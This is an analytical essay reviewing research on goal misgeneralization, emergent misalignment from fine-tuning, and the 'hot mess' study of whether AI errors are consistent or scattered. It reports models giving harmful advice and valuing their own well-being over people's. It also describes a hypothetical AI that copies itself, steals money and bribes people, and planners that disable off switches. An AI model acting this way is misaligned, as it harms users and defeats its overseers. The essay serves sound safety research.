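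Barnett seems to be right about the small lander, where talk of an objective adds nothing to the three rules. But Barnett doesn't answer Hubinger's doubt that a network could be seriously dangerous without search, because Barnett's more capable agent gets some of its power from subroutines that search. In a related discussion, a commenter compared three prisoners. One thinks only about escape, another would leave only through an open door, and the third lives like the second but spends an hour a day planning an escape. The third is psychologically similar to the second but almost as great a security problem as the first. Similarly, a network could run on heuristics nearly all the time, yet most of its danger could come from the occasional search.

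Langosco and colleagues offer a way to say when talk of a goal is more than a redescription. Let $\tau$ be the path a system takes in a test. They compute $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, the probability of that path if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, averaged over many possible reward functions. They also compute $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, the probability of the path if it came from a "device", meaning a policy with no goal, averaged over many such policies. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system gets low reward and, on average over its test paths,

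$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

They tested this in a small grid world. For paths that led to the goal's location in training, $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ was 14.1 and $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ was 30, so the paths almost certainly came from an agent. When the start had moved and the path went nowhere in particular, the values were 72 and 69, and the probability of an agent was only 7%. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. It also uses only behaviour, so a table of stored moves that led to the old location from every square would count as an agent, as a planner would.

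### Trained agents with the wrong target

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on versions where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran, quite skilfully, to the end of the level.

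Someone who only counted coins would have missed this and might have seen partial success. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, describes a trained agent that got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent kept moving right, past the coin, instead of seeking it out. The small difference could have come from its being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

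Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent was heading for instead of the coin. Their training method used an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the end wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. A planner that chose its moves by the critic's estimates would have stayed at the wall. The agent's behaviour fits the rule "go right" better, although the experiment does not rule out a search that uses some other score.

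The agents in these experiments were feedforward networks, which pass information through a fixed series of layers, so the result can occur without search. Other games gave similar results. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they picked the gem 89% of the time.

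The CoinRun agents went for the coin far more often when just 2% of their training levels had it in a random place. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay took this as evidence that networks tend to learn the intended lesson once the data distinguish it from the alternatives, since the agents could have learned many strange rules that also fitted the extra levels. This is encouraging, but developers have to know to vary the coin's position.

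*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes cases from a wider range of systems. Under its definition, a network misgeneralizes its goal if it could do the intended task in the new setting after a little tuning, but its behaviour there fits some other task. The network doesn't have to represent a goal internally to meet this definition.

In one experiment, an agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed each time. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent competently followed this partner too, although it lost points for each wrong visit and could observe the losses. It ended with a large negative score, far worse than the 0 or 1 that an agent moving at random would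 usually get. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which would also usually score 0 or 1.

Two other cases are grid worlds. In one, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. In its 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. In the other, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it could clear the forest, its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to chop less. In a version where a cleared forest never grew back, it cut down every tree. The agent's own growing skill produced the unfamiliar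 situation without any move to a new environment, which makes it harder to rely on a system staying near its training data.

Some of these failures are minor. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher output "What's 6?" before answering.

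These experiments show that a network can behave competently but wrongly without search. They are weak evidence of how common this is, because the researchers designed most of the cases to produce it, as Shah and colleagues point out. A rule like "follow the partner" also wouldn't lead to the catastrophe in their fictional example, which involves planning. In it, a programming AI has learned to aim for people clicking "merge" on its code. It comes to understand its own situation, develops a new plan, copies itself onto other computers, and steals billions of dollars to bribe people to click.

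### Bad behaviour that spreads

The agents above misapplied one habit inside one game. Language models allow a broader test of whether bad behaviour stays in the context where a network learned it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, giving already trained models a little more training, on coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. This also changed how the models behaved outside coding.

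Instead, GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) mention answers that told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was most pronounced in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models, and it did not arise when the code was secure or when users had asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

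Later work found a clearer pattern in how the behaviour spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran 822 questions through models before fine-tuning and recorded the activity in a middle layer. They measured how far each question's activity was from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the questions closest to that average drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. In the models without fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

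The correlation of −0.73 probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the best correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. In three of their four datasets, the questions closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Still, the bad behaviour does concentrate around the training data if one measures distance in the network's own representations, which supports a version of Millidge's claim.

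A prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data can be very different from a person's sense of how related the two are. When Li and colleagues rewrote their fine-tuning data as code instead of conversation, or the reverse, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built 12 datasets by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment carried over more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. A developer who found bad medical advice in the training data and tested the model only on medical questions might miss worse behaviour when it gives financial advice.

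In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to make the bad examples harmless, by diluting them with good ones or by other means. This seemed to work on ordinary questions. They then asked the questions again with an added feature resembling the bad examples. For instance, they asked the models trained on insecure code to answer in the form of a Python string.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from training |
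|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% ordinary recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

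In the first row, the question "How do I make a quick buck?" drew no misaligned answers, but adding "in the maritime industry" brought the rate to 4.3%. The last row revises one of the original results, since Betley and colleagues had found no misalignment in the models trained on code for teaching. (GPT-4o, unlike GPT-4.1, still showed very little.)

So failures can stay confined to a context, as the case for heuristic networks predicts. A model that misbehaves in only a few contexts does less harm overall, but it also passes the usual tests. Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuning on good examples of almost any kind brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of questions. Given the results of Dubiński and colleagues, those models may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the original bad data.

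Models can learn to misbehave from training data that contains nothing bad. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned behaviour that was right in the training context, then repeated it in a similar-looking context where it was wrong. Before this training, the models represented the two contexts in much the same way, so the training changed their responses to both. The lander made the same kind of mistake, but it relied on the colour red rather than a resemblance between contexts.

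How strong these effects are varies a great deal. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, on prompts from outside the subject of the fine-tuning. Where a model showed a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after it, they scored the change as

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always behaves badly. The averages ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. The very low score may partly reflect a fine-tuning method that left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. The model with the highest score also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, and the share of coherent answers fell in all eight. Some of what looks like a change of aims may therefore be damage to skills.

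*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that these findings are fragile. The apparent ability of a few good examples to correct misaligned models almost immediately depended largely on the length of the responses in the data. When the difference in length was removed, the models could go in and out of misalignment repeatedly.

It is unclear what kind of network these results describe. Some researchers think that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona", a single internal feature that affects behaviour everywhere, which would be closer to one wrong goal than to many separate rules. Li and colleagues disagree, partly because models told to play an evil character misbehaved regardless of how far a question was from the fine-tuning data. They also extracted the supposed general direction of misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice,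 which made the second model worse. Their evidence favours something more like context-dependent rules, at least for these models. Most of these experiments score single answers to single questions, so they show models behaving badly in new situations but not carrying out long, difficult projects there.

### How far the skill reaches

A heuristic network can do harm competently only when its situation differs enough from training that following the learned rule no longer achieves the intended aim, but is similar enough that its skills still work. Moving the coin in CoinRun meets both conditions because everything else in the level stays the same. Turning the agent's view upside down makes its skills fail too, so the agent gets stuck.

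A searching network depends much less on new situations resembling familiar ones. Like the key-collecting planner that could work out what an unfamiliar lever was for, it stays competent in a wider range of situations, including those where the best way to pursue a wrong aim looks nothing like its earlier behaviour.

How much wider the range is depends on the training. Langosco and colleagues treat varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because agents trained with too little variety tend to memorize sequences of moves that fail anywhere new. Adding variety to correct one wrong rule also tends to make the network's skills more robust, which lets it follow any remaining wrong rules in more situations. If a language model was trained on a large part of the internet, much ordinary office work is already similar enough to its training for its heuristics to work. A network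 can also combine heuristics with search. If the lander's rule for red ground called a route-finding subroutine, the lander would fly around the cliff and land safely in the crater.

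## Whether AI failures are consistent or erratic: the measurements

A planner with the wrong goal, such as collecting keys, would pursue that goal on every run, while a network whose rules no longer fit its situation might act quite differently from one run to the next. If these patterns tend to hold, researchers can learn something about how AI fails by giving a model the same task many times and checking whether it repeats the same mistakes.

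### The hot mess survey

In many stories of dangerous AI, a very intelligent machine pursues one goal with great consistency. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned the link between intelligence and consistency in his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He noted that humans seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they sabotage themselves and keep changing their goals. He suggested that greater intelligence may usually make behaviour less coherent.

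To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, including machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people, one of whom had also written a list, sorted the entities by intelligence. Six others sorted them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal could explain an entity's behaviour. None of them knew the hypothesis. Within each group of living creatures, organizations and machine learning models, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

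The people who ranked intelligence largely agreed with each other, but those who ranked coherence often didn't, possibly because they each understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and also noted that a crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand less of what a crow does.

One commenter pointed out that an organization can become well known by being intelligent or by being coherent, while one that is neither is rarely listed. That alone could make the two qualities look opposed among famous organizations. Another commenter noticed that a thermostat counts as extremely coherent on this scale, although it only follows a rule. So would Barnett's lunar lander, which means a system can be "coherent" in the survey's sense without running an internal search.

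A footnote in the essay restated the hypothesis as a statistical claim about *bias* and *variance*, which doesn't depend on people's subjective judgments.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, among them Sohl-Dickstein, turned the footnote into an experiment. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

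Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely the model's answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if the mistakes cancel out on average.

For a question with four options where A is correct, each answer can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so a correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). An answer's error is its squared distance from (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 0 for a correct answer and 2 for a wrong one. The table shows four invented models that each answer the question ten times.

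| Answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B every time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

In the third row, the average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. Six wrong answers out of ten give an average error of 1.2, and the remaining 0.72 is variance. The models in the second and third rows are right equally often, but the model in the second row gives the same answer every time it is wrong.

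The model in the last row has the highest error-incoherence, although it fails in only one way. If a model fails a question at rate $r$ and always picks the same wrong option, its error-incoherence on that question is $1-r$. A failure that is rare on a given question therefore counts as mostly variance, even if it takes the same form every time.

This example uses the Brier score, one of the error measures in the study. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

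$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(y,f)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $f$ is the set of probabilities the model gives to the options in one attempt, and $\bar f$ is their geometric mean over all attempts, rescaled to add up to 1. The left-hand side is the average cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for probabilities. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. Both versions gave similar results. For a set of questions, they divided the sum of the variances by the total error.

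Statisticians normally estimate bias and variance by training a model repeatedly and comparing the results. This study instead compared repeated attempts by the same trained model. The attempts varied because text generation involves random sampling and, on some tasks, because the prompts contained different examples.

### Longer attempts and less consistent errors

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; MMLU, which covers general knowledge; SWE-bench, where a model works as an agent to fix bugs in real software; and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They collected at least 30 attempts at every question. For GPQA and MMLU, they varied the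 example questions in the prompt, using ten different sets with three attempts for each.

On SWE-bench, automatic tests check each repair. If an attempt passes a test with probability $p$, the error is $1-p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, is $p$. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that a test that failed in one attempt would pass in another.

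Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them, or by how many actions it took, and divided them into equal groups. The groups with longer attempts had higher error-incoherence in all the models, though the increase was steeper in some than in others. On GPQA, the Qwen3 models of different sizes followed almost the same line, even though the larger ones made fewer mistakes. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers to a question about being disconnected on almost every attempt. (The evidence from the safety questions is less complete than it looks, because the detailed results leave out sets of multiple-choice questions that showed no noticeable trend.)

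Long attempts usually mean hard questions, but difficulty alone doesn't guarantee the result. One commenter thought the result was trivial because harder questions lead to more mistakes, and more mistakes mean more variance. But a model can fail a hard task in the same way every time. For example, a software test that no attempt ever passes has an error-incoherence of zero.

Hägele and colleagues held difficulty fixed by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, divided at that question's median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

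The structure of the questions could explain even this correlation. Suppose a quick use of a formula gives option B, while a longer derivation has several steps at which a slip leads to A, C or D. Short attempts will then agree with each other more often than long ones, whether a model or a person is reasoning. The experiment can't rule this out, and Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism. The correlation can still help predict whether failures on long tasks will be scattered, but it is weak evidence that long reasoning makes a model lose track of its goal.

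Another result suggests that longer reasoning isn't harmful in itself. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, which lets a model think for longer before it answers, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may instead mean that the model is having trouble, or that there are many ways to get the question wrong.

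Hägele and colleagues suggest that random errors build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. If each of $T$ steps adds the same consistent error $m$ and an independent random error with variance $s^2$, the final bias² is $T^2m^2$ and the final variance is $Ts^2$. The consistent part grows faster, so variance's share of the error would fall as tasks got longer. For that share to rise, the model might, for example, correct its consistent errors along the way, or an early random slip might send all the later steps in a different direction.

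### Averaging several answers

Scattered errors have one convenient property, which is that averaging removes them. If $E$ independent answers are combined into one average,

$$\text{error}_E=\text{bias}^2+\frac{\text{variance}}{E}.$$

Averaging ten answers from the third model in the table would cut its error from 1.2 to about 0.55 and its error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.13. Averaging would not change either figure for the model that always answers B.

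Hägele and colleagues checked this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaging them in groups of $E$, with $E$ up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to $1/E$, as the formula predicts, and the bias stayed the same. So a developer who knows that a model's errors are scattered can easily reduce them on questions with a short answer by averaging several answers. Averaging works less well for agents, because some of their actions, such as deleting a file, can't be undone and averaged with other attempts.

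### Larger models

More capable models might make more consistent mistakes, which would be a warning sign if consistent mistakes come from stable wrong goals. Hägele and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. As the models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest ones was noisy.

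A larger model can have higher error-incoherence and still be less erratic overall, because error-incoherence measures variance as a share of total error. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 on hard questions, and a larger model cuts bias² by a factor of ten and variance by a factor of three. Total error falls from 1 to about 0.22, but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.77. Similarly, in the Qwen3 models, bias fell at about the same rate on easy and hard questions as the models grew, but variance fell more slowly on the hard ones.

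According to the study's abstract, larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, calls this a selective summary, because in most experiments error-incoherence fell or stayed the same as models got larger. In the Gemma 3 family, for instance, it fell on four of the five question groups and rose slightly on the hardest.

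Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs each experiment, since two of the three settings in the main comparison show a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. However, one of those two is the 2023 survey, and the other uses tiny networks trained on an artificial task. The evidence from actual language models is mixed. Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship "inconsistent" in their blog post about the study, which seems fair.

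### Networks that imitate an optimizer

The artificial task is closer to the dispute about search than the quizzes are. Hägele and colleagues wrote a simple optimizer that starts at a random point and takes small steps toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables,

$$f(x)=\tfrac12(x-b)^{\mathsf T}A(x-b).$$

The bowl's lowest point was at $b$. The matrix $A$ had a condition number of 50, so the bowl curved 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest. Transformers with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters were trained on 20,000 recorded descents to predict each step from the current position.

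The trained networks then made their own descents, adding each predicted step to their position before predicting the next. Hägele and colleagues ran them for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, then measured how far the average end point was from the bottom (the bias) and how widely the end points were scattered (the variance). Both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long series of steps.

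If that held for advanced AI, it would be good news about searching networks, since the classic fear is that a network will become a reliable optimizer before it has the right objective. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the small networks missed the bottom because they lacked the ability to reach it, which is different from optimizing for another target. Sohl-Dickstein disputed that this distinction was clear. He also argued that measured trends in simple systems have often continued in much larger ones, and said he trusts such trends more than thought experiments.

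The objection seems right for this experiment. Every descent in the training data headed for the same point, so no second goal fitted the data equally well, unlike in the game with chests, where collecting keys did. A network could hardly have learned to pursue a wrong goal competently. The variance also has a different source than in the quizzes. The networks always chose the most likely next digit, so their end points differed only because they started from different points.

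Hägele and colleagues say the task can be seen as an attempt to train a mesa-optimizer. But a network can learn to map the current position to the next step, which would make it an amortised copy of an optimizer. The researchers did not examine whether the networks internally calculated anything like the slope of the bowl.

### Two sources of consistent error

A model can be consistently wrong because it didn't learn what training rewarded, or because training rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the bias again:

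$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}+\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

The first term measures how far the model's behaviour departs, on average, from the training objective, and the second measures how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. Suppose the developers of the maze with red doors wanted the agent to leave the maze but rewarded it for reaching any door, including cupboard doors. If the agent heads for red things, the difference between "red" and "door" belongs to the first term, and the difference between "door" and "exit" belongs to the second.

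Hägele and colleagues believe that the second term was negligible in their tasks, since a correct answer to a science question is exactly what the developers want. When the training objective is flawed, they expect the second term to dominate eventually, because greater capability shrinks both the variance and the first term. A very capable model would then pursue the flawed objective quite consistently, so they want more research on reward hacking and badly specified objectives. Their forecast of erratic failures therefore covers only goals that nobody trained the model to pursue.

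The forecast has a weak point even there. A goal that training did not distinguish from the intended one shows up only when the two goals lead to different behavior, and ordinary science questions and software repairs seldom create that situation. Langosco and colleagues created it by moving the coin in CoinRun, and the agents' errors were highly consistent.

### Disputes over the word "coherence"

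Many complaints about the study concern its vocabulary. The version in the programme of ICLR, a machine learning conference, uses "incoherence" for what the revised paper calls "error-incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent acts without any purpose. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the study switches between this meaning and its own technical one. It gives the example of a broken model that returns the same answer to every question, which is perfectly coherent by the study's measure.

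Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model. One of the researchers wrote under the post that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. In the earlier abstract, which appears in the conference listing, Hägele and colleagues said that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. In the revised abstract, they say this only of the models' failures. A heading in the blog post changed from "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". Sohl-Dickstein took the blame for the original post, which he said they wrote much more hastily than the paper.

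The same researcher also mentioned a kind of consistency that the study did not measure, which is whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. This matters for agents. Suppose an agent gets the same task 30 times and steadily pursues a different wrong goal each time. Its errors would look scattered across attempts, even though its behavior within each attempt would be coherent.

A second criticism in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* is that a tiny bias isn't necessarily harmless, even in a model whose error-incoherence is almost 1, such as one with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would still be in "a much better position", because any wrong goal it pursued would vary between copies and over time. This is less reassuring if a single failure can do a lot of damage.

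The post also criticizes the study for ruling out deceptive alignment by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, since a deceptive model would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, and its errors would count as bias. That is true once the model acts on its goal. Before then, a test would find only its ordinary mistakes, which could be as inconsistent as any other model's. And if the model acted on its goal in only one of every hundred attempts at a task, those failures would have an error-incoherence of 0.99 under the formula above.

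Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect erratic behaviour. A language model generating text is a dynamical system, meaning its state changes step by step according to some rule. Only a vanishingly small fraction of possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed objective, so developers should not expect to get one without considerable effort. Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote this part of the critical post, replies that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training finds them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said the point was that every useful property takes work. If so, the argument gives no reason to think that consistent optimization is harder to train than grammar, and companies are working hard on agents that can complete long tasks.

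Another commenter made the best case for the study's relevance. If a network were very good at achieving things in unfamiliar situations but had the wrong objective, it would normally identify the best action for that objective and take it every time, so its failures would be consistent. Erratic failures are therefore some evidence against that combination, though the commenter thought the evidence was extremely weak.

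The study measures behaviour and does not show whether any of the models search internally. The CoinRun agents seem to have followed a rule like "go right" and failed consistently. A planner could fail erratically if its estimates of each plan's value were noisy, and in some games a good planner has to be unpredictable. (In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same move soon loses to anyone who notices.) Finding scattered errors therefore helps predict what failures will look like, but does not show which kind of network produced them.

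### Preferences that become more consistent

One prominent study, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), seems to point the other way. It asked 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The pairs came from a set of 500 outcomes, and the models had to answer with just "A" or "B". The study presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate how often a model preferred one outcome to the other.

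They then tested whether a single scale of value could explain all the choices. In their model, the value of an outcome $o$ varies from one occasion to the next around an average $\mu_o$ with variance $\sigma_o^2$, following a normal distribution. Outcomes vary independently of each other, so the choice between $x$ and $y$ depends on the gap between their averages, measured in standard deviations of the difference:

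$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The probability that the model picks $x$ is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below $z$. If $x$ is worth 1 more than $y$ on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

The scale fitted the choices of larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, but $z$ to $x$. If a model decided every pair by flipping a coin, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. In the largest models, less than 1% of triples did.

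Other results look more like the preferences of a planner. Larger models valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results, as a rational gambler would. In 20 small scenarios where one starting state was more likely than another to lead to a good outcome, larger models valued the starting states more according to where they were likely to lead. This effect disappeared when the probabilities in the scenarios were unrealistic. A simple statistical model could use the models' internal activity to predict how much they valued each outcome, and its predictions were more accurate for larger models.

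Some of these consistent preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If these preferences affect the model's behavior, they are also statistical biases, so averaging more answers would not remove them.

These results conflict less with those of Hägele and colleagues than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated answers before testing whether the preferences were consistent, which removes much of the variation that error-incoherence measures. A model's average ranking could be very orderly even if its answers differ between attempts. Mazeika and colleagues also asked for one-letter answers with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues found the most variation in long attempts. So larger models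 may have more consistent tendencies when they make quick choices and still fail unpredictably on long tasks.

Critics doubted that the choices reveal values at all, because in several cases the order of the two options affected the answer more than their content did. The researchers replied that a model expresses indifference this way when it has to choose, as a person who doesn't care might always say "A". They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always says "A" is counted as choosing each outcome half the time, as an indifferent model should be. This doesn't answer another objection, that a forced choice on a questionnaire may be poor evidence of what a model does elsewhere. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they valued most a little over 60% of the time.

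*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether six models' numerical answers about the value of items and offers fit a single dollar scale. None of the models passed all the tests. Different types of question often gave values that differed by large amounts relative to the prices, and sometimes they reversed which offer was better. The tests covered only three subject areas, with 15 answers per question, and concerned prices rather than choices between states of the world, but they suggest that consistency in one format need not carry over to another.

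*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests more directly for internal goals. The researchers again found coherent rankings when they asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They then gave the models tasks and varied whether the attached consequence was one the model had ranked high or low. Other language models compared the results blind and found that the work was no better when the model preferred the consequence. Other cues in the prompt did change the quality, so the judges could detect a difference.

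The models may not have treated the promised consequences as real, in which case even a strong preference would have had no effect. If they did treat them as real, the rankings are not learned objectives of the kind a searching network uses to choose what to do, because they made no visible difference to how well the models performed.

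## How much damage failures without a stable goal can do

If the failures of very capable AI turn out to be mostly erratic, as Hägele and colleagues expect, there are good reasons to think they would be less dangerous than the failures of a planner competently pursuing a wrong goal.

Random errors partly cancel out. If a hospital's purchasing agent places 10,000 orders a year, and each is $100 too large or too small at random, the year's total will typically be off by about $10,000. An agent that steers an extra $100 from every order to a favoured supplier would cost the hospital $1 million in the same year.

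An agent that makes random errors also gains nothing by hiding them or preventing a repair, whereas the planner that collected keys would score higher if it disabled its off switch. (A network without a goal could still have a habit of working around obstacles, and might treat a shutdown command as one. But it would not search for new ways to avoid shutdown.)

Trying again often works too, as Hägele and colleagues observe. If a model fails at a task 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, a user who can recognize a failure and tries up to three times will end up without a success only one time in a million.

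### Actions that cannot be undone

These benefits shrink or disappear when an error has permanent effects. An order that is $100 too small makes up for one that is $100 too large, but giving one patient too little of a drug doesn't make up for giving another too much. Trying again can add to the danger. If each attempt at a task has a 1% chance of deleting the only copy of a database, three attempts have nearly a 3% chance of deleting it. An agent with a one in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error with each action has a 63% chance of making at least one such error over 10,000 actions.

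In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The AI can cause this accident without having a wrong goal, but only if it is in charge of the plant. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that people will use more capable AIs more widely, give them more freedom to act and check their work less. The essay is mainly about AIs that deliberately work against their developers, but this part of the argument applies equally to careless ones. If a new model fails a tenth as often per action but takes a hundred times as many actions, it will cause ten times as many failures.

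Developers can guard against some irreversible errors by keeping backups or requiring a person's approval, but they have to recognize the risky steps in advance.

### A thousand copies of one model

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one model, and each copy fails on 1% of days. If the copies fail independently, an average of 10 will fail each day, and the chance that 50 or more fail on the same day is less than one in a billion billion. With 50 people on call to take over from failed copies, the company would be safe. The table compares this with two cases in which the copies share a trigger, such as an unusual message that reaches all of them.

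| Why copies fail | Average failures per day | Chance that 50 or more fail on a given day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each fails independently on 1% of days | 10 | practically zero |
| A trigger makes all fail on 0.5% of days; otherwise each fails independently 0.5% of the time | about 10 | 0.5% |
| A trigger makes all fail on 1% of days | 10 | 1% |

The average is the same throughout, but in the last row all 1,000 copies fail together about three or four times a year. More generally, if $n$ copies each fail with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two copies' failures is $\rho$, the number of failures has variance

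$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

With 1,000 copies and $p=0.01$, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 10.4.

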